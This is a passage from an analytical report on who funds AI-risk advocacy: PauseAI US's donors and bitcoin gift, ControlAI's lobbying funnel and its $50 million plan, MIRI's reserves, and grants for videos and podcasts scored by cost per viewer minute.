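Almost nine-tenths of the money went to salaries for three full-time employees. Elmore led the group, Lee Green had just joined to run its operations, and Felix De Simone organised volunteers and lobbied Congress from Washington. For the first half of 2025 they promised a protest every quarter, leafleting and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events for the public. De Simone would also try to build better relationships with important congressional offices.

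Some of their plans were more speculative. They were working with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a California ballot measure that would make AI developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. The measure still needed a funder. They also offered to act as the plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies, a role they thought few other groups would accept.

PauseAI US was far smaller than FLI. The $8 million that FLI put into its Protect What's Human advertisements in 2026 would have funded PauseAI US for about 27 years.

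Tax law also limited how much of its budget the group could spend on lobbying. The group chose the fixed lobbying limit for charities, which at this level of spending would allow about $59,000 of lobbying a year, including less than $15,000 of grassroots lobbying. Its workshops on writing to California legislators about SB 1047 were the kind of work that counts towards the grassroots limit. Emails supporting a pause treaty would generally count towards neither limit.

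The appeal raised $100,000, which PauseAI US described as more than a third of its 2025 budget. Manifund charged a 5 per cent sponsorship fee, so the group would have had about $95,000 to spend, enough to last until late April. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records a $100,000 grant from Manifund's charity in 2024 for "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2". This is almost certainly the same money, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

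### One bitcoin

Most of the $100,000 came from one bitcoin given by Colbourn, whose own moratorium project had received $30,000 from Lightspeed in 2023. Bitcoin's price rose from under $70,000 to almost $100,000 during November 2024, so his donation must have been worth at least two-thirds of the total and may have been worth nearly all of it.

By his figure, giving the coin itself instead of selling it and giving the cash let him donate about 32 per cent more. Britain taxed gains of this kind at 24 per cent from the end of October 2024. If he had bought the coin for next to nothing and it was now worth $90,000, selling it would have left him $68,400 to give after $21,600 in tax, and the full $90,000 is 32 per cent more than that. He had therefore probably bought the coin very cheaply. Austin Chen of Manifund helped him route the gift so that it would qualify.

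Colbourn thought humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if campaigns like this one won a global moratorium. He saw no point in being rich when the world ended, and he urged other people worth at least seven figures to give similar amounts. He was disappointed that the large AI safety funders still focused on technical work, which he did not expect to succeed in time.

He also said he intended to give PauseAI a similar amount. He seems to have done so, since the €95,000 listed under his name is close to the price of one bitcoin at the end of 2024.

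### Bets on catastrophe

Colbourn's pessimism helped him raise money in another way. In 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US at Colbourn's request. In return, he promised to pay the donor, or a charity the donor chose, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both payments would rise with inflation, and Colbourn would owe each one only if more than a billion people were alive on its due date.

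This works like a loan that Colbourn repays only if the world survives. He would pay back $7,500 for the $5,000, so, ignoring the delay, he expects to gain if he thinks the chance of survival is below two-thirds. The donor thought survival was much more likely, and so expected a good return. If they made the deal in mid-2025, the repayment would give the donor about 25 per cent a year after inflation.

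The donor collects nothing if the world ends, and could also lose out if Colbourn is unable or unwilling to pay. They therefore published a legal template, but warned that it might not be enforceable. The population condition was easily met, so the first payment fell due in July 2026.

Colbourn was interested in larger deals of $10,000 to $250,000, preferably with repayment around 2030. He preferred donors from outside effective altruism, or at least people who would not otherwise have given to similar causes. This matters because a bet with an existing supporter might only replace a donation that PauseAI US would have received anyway. A $250,000 bet with an outsider would have covered most of a year's budget, whereas the $5,000 deal covered about six days.

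### Was PauseAI US a good use of money?

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about effective altruism, published the most detailed case for giving to PauseAI US. In late 2024 he reviewed 28 organisations working on AI policy and put it among his top five, along with the AI Safety and Governance Fund, CAIP, MIRI and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems. With more money, he would have funded PauseAI too.

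Dickens preferred advocacy to policy research and technical work. He was 80 per cent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, and he thought it avoided groups that put extinction risk first or opposed AI companies. He initially treated its support for a group as a reason to look elsewhere. A reader objected that a funder can be wrong about many things without its support being a reliable sign that a group is bad. Dickens accepted that Open Philanthropy's support was only weak or moderate evidence against a group, and said it had hardly mattered because he had looked at what each group did.

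He also answered the objection that a popular movement might delay useful AI for too long. He argued that getting AI sooner benefits only people alive now, while extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A mass movement could also drift from its purpose, but he thought private lobbying had already done so.

These arguments support public campaigning in general. Between the two PauseAI groups, Dickens leaned towards PauseAI US because most of the big AI companies have their headquarters in the United States.

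Someone raising money for the AI Safety and Governance Fund, another of his top five, told him in a comment that PauseAI was probably doing more harm than good and that PauseAI US was the worse of the two. The commenter's main example was a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to the commenter, OpenAI was only helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Most of the protesters had come because of the risk of extinction, and some felt misled when they learned the details.

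The commenter also said that PauseAI's website had once presented a society-wide collapse caused by AI hacking as more likely than not, which might lead anyone who knew about cybersecurity to dismiss the rest of the case. PauseAI's leaders corrected the page after the commenter complained, but the commenter wasn't sure they had a way to prevent similar mistakes. The commenter still advised Dickens to give to PauseAI if he insisted on funding either group, because PauseAI US seemed especially likely to do something that would backfire.

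Dickens had already read about the Pentagon protest and thought it was less serious than the commenter did. He thought that a better protest group could have avoided the mistake, but that PauseAI US was still more competent than most protest groups that might exist.

Preferring to fund nobody is a reasonable response to a group that misleads its own supporters, but to call the group net-negative, the commenter would have to show that its mistakes made officials or experts less willing to act, and that this outweighed whatever support it had won. Neither the commenter nor Dickens had such evidence. The commenter was also competing for the same donations, but the criticism was specific enough to check. Donors will probably side with Dickens if they believe public pressure is badly needed, but not if they think credibility with experts is scarcer.

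Smaller donors' gifts were together worth far less than Colbourn's single coin. One of these donors thought big funders neglected broad public campaigns partly because of their ideology, and liked that PauseAI US was willing to talk about job losses, which most voters understand more easily than extinction. The same donor gave more after PauseAI US led the groups working on existential risk in an online vote on how to divide a pot of donations. PauseAI US was outside the winning places at the time, but the donor took the votes as a sign of wide support.

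### FLI's grant to PauseAI US

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded PauseAI US $200,000 to raise public awareness and involve communities in "responsible AI development" (*PauseAI US*, 2026). FLI published the grant entry on 12 May 2026 but probably awarded the money in 2025. The entry's description is identical to one in FLI's public engagement programme, which was due to choose its recipients in June 2025.

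The award may also have covered only the first year of a longer project. The programme allowed projects of up to three years but formally awarded only the first year's money, and later payments depended on progress. It's unclear whether PauseAI US asked for more than one year of funding.

Together with the $100,000 from Manifund, FLI's grant would have covered almost exactly one year of the budget. But the Manifund money would have run out in late April at the planned rate of spending, so the group must have found other donations, cut its spending or waited to fill the gap. Around then it gained its own charitable status and stopped using Manifund as a sponsor. Manifund's fee on a $200,000 grant would have been $10,000.

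In late 2024 Elmore told voters in the online donation contest that she had no big funders. She later said that PauseAI US had many, including FLI and SFF, and that it had a healthier mix of donors than most charities in effective altruism. But FLI's grant alone was about two-thirds of its planned yearly budget.

If FLI's gift to PauseAI was $500,000, FLI gave the two groups $700,000 in total, about five times what Lightspeed had given all pause projects in 2023. That was less than 3 per cent of the $26.7 million that FLI granted in 2025. A grant that was small for FLI could therefore determine whether either group kept its staff.

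### Stop AI

Stop AI, a separate American group, uses civil disobedience and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Its supporters hoped a trial would let it argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking a law to prevent a greater harm. Its budget and main donors do not appear to be public. Dickens listed it among the groups he would not fund. He saw some case for blocking AI companies' offices, but a much weaker one for blocking traffic.

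American tax law makes this kind of protest particularly hard to fund. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status to a peace group whose main activity was holding demonstrations where it urged people to break local laws. A fiscal sponsor that paid for similar protests would risk its own tax-exempt status, so a group like Stop AI has to rely mainly on people who will give without a tax deduction.

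## How did ControlAI and MIRI pay for campaigns to prohibit superintelligence?

ControlAI does not take small donations. It invites individuals considering giving at least $100,000, about a third of PauseAI US's yearly budget, to get in touch. That makes it dependent on a few rich donors, whom it does not name in its public appeal.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. He had worked on policy at Conjecture, a London company that researches how to keep AI under control, and the two organisations stayed close. Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy later became ControlAI's US director, and another co-founder, Gabriel Alfour, wrote its fundraising plan with Miotti and Amadori. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, as the plan is titled, was published in April 2026. It says that ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession up to mid-2024, including the one against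 deepfakes that it shared with FLI. At the end of 2024, ControlAI dropped every subject except the risk that superintelligence will cause human extinction.

### What ControlAI discloses about its money

According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI operates as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. The British form is common among nonprofits and has members instead of shareholders. ControlAI is not a registered charity, and English law does not let a charity exist mainly to change the law. Donors get no tax deduction in either country.

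Both legal forms let organizations keep much of their finances private. An American 501(c)(4) must publish a yearly tax return but can leave out its donors' names, and with an extension its 2025 return is not due until November 2026. A small British company can file accounts that omit its income and spending. ControlAI asks for $50 million a year but does not give its current budget, so there are no yearly figures like those for FLI.

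One donor's name is public because ControlAI registered to lobby in Germany. The Bundestag (2026) requires lobbyists to report large gifts, and ControlAI reported between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. Nearly all of it came from Secure Future Research, as an unrestricted donation. The entry does not give the source of that organisation's money.

The €120,000 can't be ControlAI's whole income, because it had at least nine employees during 2025 and that sum would have paid each of them about €13,000. The entry gives a Washington address, so it may cover only the American organisation, where about one person was briefing Congress. A gift of that size could plausibly have paid for that person. The register would then be missing ControlAI's British income and its sources. SFF's published grant lists don't supply the missing information.

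### From a cold email to a speech in Parliament

ControlAI modelled its lobbying on a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from one step to the next and tries to improve the worst step. Miotti and colleagues argue that most AI safety work depends on exceptional people with good taste and is hard to repeat. They wanted targets simple enough that a new graduate could take one and try to raise it.

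| Step | What ControlAI counts | UK result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold contact | Approaches to lawmakers it does not know | It approached all of them |
| Briefing | Meetings about extinction risk | More than 160 |
| Request for support | Signatures on its campaign statement | 125 |
| Public statement | Speeches, articles and interviews on extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, by lawmakers it has briefed | 21 |
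| Action in Parliament | Debates and amendments | Two House of Lords debates and one amendment |

The campaign began in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that by January 2026 a team of fewer than 15 people had won support from more than 110 UK lawmakers. About half the lawmakers it briefed had signed. The count reached 125 on 5 May 2026. These figures suggest about eight signatures a month up to January and about five a month afterwards, though the January count of 110 is a minimum. By then, ControlAI had started to put more effort into what its supporters did after signing.

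The number of signatures also overstates how many people the meetings persuaded. ControlAI's success rate was 48.5 per cent, counting only politicians who did not already support the campaign. Applied to 160 meetings, that gives about 78 signatures. Most of the other 47 or so must have come from lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting. ControlAI thinks emails from constituents brought in between five and ten signatures. Lawmakers who agree to meet a group they have never heard of are probably more open to its message than those who ignore its email, so the success rate could fall as ControlAI works through the rest.

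A bigger limitation is that the statement the lawmakers signed calls only for Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised to do. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and warns that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, but a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a prohibition. This is in tension with ControlAI's own argument that vague concern about AI leads to weak laws and that only a specific understanding of extinction risk is enough. It may still be a sensible first request, because a lawmaker who has signed something mild is easier to approach again. But the 125 signatures are evidence of support for regulation, and the 21 public statements are better evidence of how far the specific message has spread.

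In March 2026, ControlAI advised on an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May. A power to shut down British data centres would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, particularly as the leading developers train most of their models abroad. ControlAI has also written its own bill, which the actor Stephen Fry has endorsed, and is looking for an MP to introduce it.

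The method has also worked quite well in Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Miotti, Leahy, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and two of FLI's leaders testified at them. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign for a prohibition, the demand that matters most to it, so its results there should be better evidence of how well the method works for that demand.

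### What a signature cost

Without ControlAI's budget, nobody can calculate what it paid for each supporter, but staff time allows a rough estimate. About three people worked on the UK Parliament for 16 months, which is four person-years, or about eight working days per signature. If each person cost an assumed $100,000 to $200,000 a year including overheads, a signature cost between $3,200 and $6,400. Charging the time of all 9 to 15 employees to the UK campaign would raise the range to between $9,600 and $32,000. That is too high because many of them were doing other work, though it still leaves out advertising.

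lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism, but it is an assessment by allies. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

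Their figures allow a slightly different test, which is the number of lawmakers divided by the staff time spent on Parliament (last column below). Two of the eight campaigns are missing because they recruited local councillors and voters.

| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Time | Parliamentary staff | Lawmakers per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
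| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
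| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI also does well on this measure, but its figure falls within Zero Hour's range. The comparison makes Zero Hour look slightly better than it should, because Zero Hour also relied on volunteers and on tens of thousands of supporters who wrote to their MPs. It also campaigned on climate change after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas very few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started.

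The comparison looks less favourable to ControlAI if it includes only MPs. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. It had therefore recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year. The Big Ask signed up 412 MPs, and the climate law it campaigned for was passed.

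The comparison supports the claim that a few junior staff can win signatures on an unfamiliar subject about as efficiently as established campaigns did on familiar ones. It doesn't establish cost-effectiveness, because it contains no spending figures for any campaign. It also includes only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it doesn't show how often a campaign gathers a good list of signatures and still fails.

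### The plan for $50 million a year

ControlAI's leaders believe that about $50 million a year would give them about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international prohibition within the next few years, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30 per cent. FLI spent a little less than $50 million in 2025, including grants, and all AI safety philanthropy that year came to close to $500 million.

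| | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | About 10% | About 30% |
| Staff to brief Congress | About 18 | Two or three times as many, with better contacts |
| Advertising team | About 6 people on $100,000–200,000 each | About 20 people on $200,000–400,000 each |
| Advertising in the US | Around 2 billion views | At least a dozen views for every citizen |
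| Work with journalists, academics and other public figures | One team, in English-speaking countries | A specialist team for each main group, and work in other regions |

With $50 million, ControlAI would also more than triple its British work and build teams like its current British one in every other G7 country and at the EU institutions. With $500 million, it would also make grants to groups with different approaches, as long as they were equally open about the danger.

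Parts of the plan depend on ControlAI improving on its existing results. Each of the 18 advocates would have about 30 members of Congress and would need to meet five to ten a month to see them all in three to six months. ControlAI's American staff of about one person had met 18 members in five months, or fewer than four a month. lgonza and the co-author report the same 18 meetings over nine months, which would make the rate less than two a month. The target is much easier to reach if meetings with congressional aides count, since the same staff had briefed more than 90 offices.

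The advertising estimates are more cautious. ControlAI assumes that $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views, depending on the price. Near the bottom of that range, every American adult would see an advertisement about three times. ControlAI thinks people need to see each main message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so it might do better to show the advertisements about 30 times to a tenth of the population. It also hopes to grow its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million in a year. About 2 per cent of subscribers now contact a lawmaker when asked. If that rate held, one email to the larger list would produce about 40,000 messages, or roughly 75 for each member of Congress. But people who join through a huge advertising campaign would probably be less committed, so the rate could fall sharply.

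The chances of success have much weaker support. Miotti and colleagues say they produced them "mostly by gut feeling" and list six things that would have to go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very quickly.
- Its lowest estimates hold, for example of how many people an advertising dollar reaches.
- The method works at this scale, and ControlAI can keep raising the money if the campaign takes longer than a year.
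- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that back a ban understand the danger well enough to write one that works.
- The United States, China and other major powers join, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

For all six conditions to have a 10 per cent chance of being met, each would need a chance of about 68 per cent, given the ones before it. At 50 per cent each, the total would be under 2 per cent. Many people who follow relations between the United States and China think the last condition alone is less likely than 68 per cent. One author later explained that two of them had guessed separately and got similar answers, but colleagues who share a view of the world often do. He had started by multiplying probabilities but gave up, because anyone can push such an estimate down by thinking of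 more obstacles. That is a fair objection to the method, but it gives a donor no particular reason to believe 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

If the estimates are right, the smaller budget would achieve more per dollar. The first $50 million would buy ten percentage points at $5 million each, while the next twenty would cost $450 million, or $22.5 million each.

The main argument for expecting so much from $50 million is that the campaign has few natural opponents. Campaigns on abortion or marijuana are expensive because each side has to outspend the other, whereas almost nobody wants to die. Proponents say their budget would be at least ten times smaller than those of other major political campaigns, but the examples they cite cost only about four to eight times as much: roughly $400 million for abortion campaigns in 2024, $185 million for marijuana legalisation that year, and $220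 million for a Californian ballot measure on gig workers.

It is also not clear that a ban has few opponents. People can agree that extinction is bad while disagreeing about whether superintelligence would cause it, and AI companies have a lot to lose from a ban. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament instead, but an international prohibition would eventually need ministers' support.

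Some critics also fear that the campaign could backfire by teaching governments how powerful AI might become. ControlAI answers that a system nobody can control is useless to any government, so countries that understand the risk will share an interest in preventing it. But a defence minister who accepts that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, yet doubts that it would escape control, has a reason to build it first. ControlAI's insistence on talking only about extinction makes more sense given this risk, because a general warning about powerful AI would be more likely to backfire.

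### How MIRI could afford to change course

MIRI could start a prohibition campaign without first finding donors for it because it had already received large sums as a research institute. In 2020, Open Philanthropy granted it $7.7 million over two years. In May 2021, MIRI announced its largest gift to date, cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter. It also announced a gift of about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who sent his meme coins to FLI that same spring.

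The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift each year until 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. More than a third of the largest donation MIRI had ever received was therefore still in reserve a year after MIRI stopped putting research first, though the donor is very unlikely to have planned this in 2021.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that research on controlling superintelligence was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the best remaining hope was an international agreement to stop. Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023. MIRI already had staff, savings and charitable status, so the decision was mostly its own, whereas a new group with the same message would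 have needed a funder to pay its first salaries.

MIRI's best-known campaign effort was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a *New York Times* bestseller that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It is unclear how much MIRI spent on it. A commercial publisher normally pays for printing and distribution, so most of MIRI's cost was probably staff time and publicity. Miotti and colleagues praise the book but cite it as a success that money can't easily repeat, because nobody can publish a book like that every week. They have a point, although a bestseller can also lead to interviews and meetings that cold emails would not.

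MIRI needed new money by the end of 2025, so it held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million by December 31. It told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would match the first $1.6 million, dollar for dollar. That is close to the total SFF recommended for MIRI, although $215,000 of that total was a speculation grant. If the match counted towards the target, other donors had to supply about $4.4 million. It is unclear how much MIRI raised.

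Some of the money that passes through MIRI still pays for research. In the same round, SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and named MIRI as the receiving charity for half of it. That half shouldn't count as money for a prohibition campaign.

### Old savings and new donors

ControlAI and MIRI both changed direction in 2024 but took different risks. ControlAI was a year old and had little to lose by dropping its work on deepfakes, but it had to keep its funders, or find new ones, while making a demand that most large donors to AI safety had avoided. MIRI risked the reputation it had built over two decades of research, but it could pay its staff while it found out whether the new work was any good.

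MIRI's savings let its leaders spend donations in ways that donors had not exactly agreed to. Someone who gave in 2021 to support mathematical research could object, much as Buterin did about FLI, that the money later paid for politics. MIRI can reasonably answer that its aim of preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence had not changed and that it had lost faith in its earlier method. ControlAI's donors since the end of 2024 have had a much clearer idea of what they were funding, though the public cannot find out who most of them are.

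Legal form also affects who can keep funding each campaign. As a 501(c)(3), MIRI can collect thousands of small deductible gifts, and the limit on its lobbying matters little while no government is negotiating the treaty it wants. ControlAI can lobby without limit for a particular amendment, but it would need 500 gifts at its $100,000 minimum to raise $50 million in a year.

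## Who paid for videos, podcasts and advertisements about AI risk?

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Funders can pay to reach an existing audience, as ControlAI did, or pay a creator to build a new one, which takes longer.

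The table lists the main known payments for media about AI risk. The last column shows what the audience was asked to support, if anything.

| Payer | Recipient or product | Amount | Year | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | $2,785,000 | By 2025 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| FTX Future Fund | Rational Animations | $400,000 | 2022 | Nothing: explained the risk |
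| Long-Term Future Fund | Robert Miles, a YouTuber | About $300,000 over three years | By 2025 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| 80,000 Hours | One video on its channel AI in Context | $126,000 | 2025 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| SFF | HitRecord's AI safety project | $1.2M | 2024 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| Donors on Manifund | Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | About $8,000 | 2025 | Nothing: explained the risk |
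| Donors on Manifund | The podcast *For Humanity* and the documentary *Making God* | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly explained the risk, going by their descriptions |
| FLI | Prizes for work on superintelligence | $70,000 | 2024 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| FLI | Prizes for work promoting an essay | $100,000–112,500 | 2025 | A halt |
| FLI | Online creators | $100,000 a month planned | From 2025 | Varies, mostly explanation |
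| FLI | AI Narrative Project | $250,000 | Published 2026 | Nothing: explained the risk |
| FLI | Protect What's Human advertisements | $8M | 2026 | Regulation |
| ControlAI | SciShow and other YouTube channels | Not published | 2025–26 | Unclear |

The videos ControlAI sponsored are the hardest to classify, because ControlAI wants a prohibition but the videos don't necessarily express its view. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

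### What FLI paid creators to make

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has paid for different kinds of messages. In 2023, it published its pause letter and made a video to mark six months since the letter. It also worked with a film company on *Artificial Escalation*, a short drama in which AI speeds up a nuclear crisis until the commanders can't keep up. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) also lists $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the technology industry. Part of that money was for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction from AI, so FLI was paying to make other groups' messages more consistent.

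In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a contest in which entrants had to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" but did not have to propose a remedy. According to FLI's *Superintelligence Imagined*, it had planned five prizes of $10,000 but added a sixth, of $20,000, for Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. Another winner, the YouTuber Dr Waku, interviewed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and said Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest. This is only Dr Waku's account, but it is rare evidence that a prize changed what somebody made.

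The 2025 contest was much closer to campaigning. According to Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, entries had to engage with an essay in which FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, urges people to "close the gates on AGI and superintelligence". Aguirre and his colleagues would judge entries partly on whether they would motivate real-world action. Suggested entries included a platform for a new political party.

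The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) largest programme for creators, the *Digital Media Accelerator*, requires less of them. It offers money for explainer videos, podcasts, newsletters and daily TikTok news. FLI favours people who already have a following and would cover AI regularly, and they must disclose its support. In September 2026, FLI's priority topics were the industry's "race-to-replace" people and how to change course, harmful incidents, and the potential loss of control over advanced systems. Creators could cover any of these without calling for a ban.

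At $100,000 a month, the accelerator would cost $1.2 million a year, about four times PauseAI US's planned budget for 2025. The accelerator had supported 30 projects by April 2026. If it had spent $1.2 million by then, the average project would have received $40,000.

Other money went to creators through fellowships. The Frame Fellowship gave 11 of them money, mentors and studio space for eight weeks in early 2026, and required 60 per cent of their output to cover AI's effects on society, which could mean either job losses or extinction. The organisers' account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, estimates that the fellows' work, at least 260 pieces, drew over 7 million views, or roughly 27,000 per piece. It is unclear who paid for the fellowship.

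Little funding was available specifically for videos advocating a pause. One call for applications, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, offered grants for videos, social media and protests that raised awareness of extreme risks or advocated a pause. The call was aimed at people who already had an audience and worked fast, and it did not state grant amounts.

### Was Open Philanthropy wary of publicity, or of a pause?

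Open Philanthropy gave Rational Animations $2.8 million, more than nine times PauseAI US's planned budget. The two grants labeled as advocacy on Open Philanthropy's 2025 list totaled only slightly more, at $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy probably would not have spent this much on cartoons that anyone could watch if it were nervous about any public discussion of AI risk. It probably also paid for other videos indirectly, because it has long been a major funder of 80,000 Hours.

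Despite its caution, Open Philanthropy paid for public communication that explained the danger of AI, but its public grants don't show it paying for any that told audiences to demand a halt. This fits Muehlhauser's preference for basic knowledge over advocacy. Charity law doesn't explain the difference, because a charity can usually also pay for a film that calls for a pause.

It is harder to show that the demand for a pause deterred Open Philanthropy. Unlike Rational Animations, PauseAI US also held protests and criticised companies by name. A better comparison would be an animation studio of similar quality that wanted to make videos calling for a pause, but there is no public record of one applying. Some of the grants to Rational Animations may also predate the March 2023 letter, in which case they would be little evidence of how Open Philanthropy saw calls for a pause afterwards.

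SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the donors on Manifund also spent their media money mainly on explaining the risk. The fixed amounts in the table come to about $5.1 million for explaining the risk, $8 million for promoting regulation and at most $112,500 for promoting a halt. ControlAI's unpublished payments could raise the last figure considerably. Still, several funders preferred explanation, so the preference can't have come only from something peculiar to Open Philanthropy, such as its ties to Anthropic.

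### What a dollar of attention costs

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Abramovitch and Manifund's Austin Chen tried to compare what donors got for their money. Abramovitch helps choose which projects Manifund supports. Both men had some interest in a favourable answer. When Chen introduced the study, he said that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators.

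The study's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. The first three terms estimate how long people watched. Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer saw a third of a video unless the creator supplied better data. The last three are weights:

- *Audience* is 1 for a random member of the human population and higher for people with more influence, money or talent.
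- *Fidelity* measures how well the video conveys something important. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, and a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles.
- *Message* runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the donor most wants people to hear.

For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported it with about $100,000 a year for three years, and he assumed that each of the channel's ten years had cost that much, for a total of $1 million. That gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He weighted the audience at 12 and the other two terms at 1, so the final score is about 379.

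He reported that good channels scored between 150 and 300. For comparison, he estimated that a dollar spent on YouTube advertising or a Super Bowl commercial buys about 8 minutes of attention. The Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as an average person. Even without the weights, Miles did about four times as well as an advertisement.

Rational Animations did worse, ranking eighth both with and without the weights, although it had more views than any other channel in the study. The channel told Abramovitch that it had spent $4.4 million from all sources. He said this was more than all the other channels combined had spent. At least by this measure, Open Philanthropy had funded one of the more expensive ways to explain AI risk.

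Mox, a San Francisco workspace, soon used the study to pitch a fellowship. Its *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 people to make videos full-time for three months. Manifund was considering running its own fellowship at Mox.

### Whose weights?

The choice of weights can affect a channel's score more than anything the study measured. If Abramovitch had given Miles's audience the same weight as Rational Animations's, which was 4, Miles's score would have fallen from 379, above the range for good channels, to 126, below it.

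Abramovitch chose 12 partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. In the discussion under *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, another posting of the study, he said he had met about 46 of them at Mox or at a local social event. He accepted that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Three people had also told him they worked in the field because of Miles.

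Abramovitch wrote that he would rather attract a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. Valuing an audience this way is sensible if the aim is to recruit researchers, but a pause campaign might well prefer the developer, who votes and may know a member of Congress.

The message weight creates a similar problem. Abramovitch gave the example of a donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and values a call to pause AI half as much. That donor would give a pause video a weight of 0.5, while a PauseAI supporter might reverse the two weightings. Donors therefore can't use the score to decide whether to fund calls for a pause, because they have to decide how much they value those calls before they can calculate it.

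Trazzi, who makes interviews and documentaries about AI, made the most detailed complaints. He said the study had missed about nine-tenths of the time people spent watching his TikTok clips. By his count, the total was 4.15 million minutes, or 160 minutes per dollar if the clips cost $26,000, as Abramovitch estimated. Abramovitch's overall weight of 0.1 gives the clips a score of 16, while Trazzi's own weights, which came to about 1, give a score of 160. Trazzi had first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it after a reader found that implausible and he compared it with the weights for other channels.

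Trazzi also found that the study had credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for FLI's whole channel. He counted about 1 million for the podcast. He thought the study's estimate that people watch a third of a podcast was far too high, since his own most popular ones averaged 12 per cent. Abramovitch replied that he had used creators' own data where they supplied it, and that readers could put their own weights into his spreadsheet.

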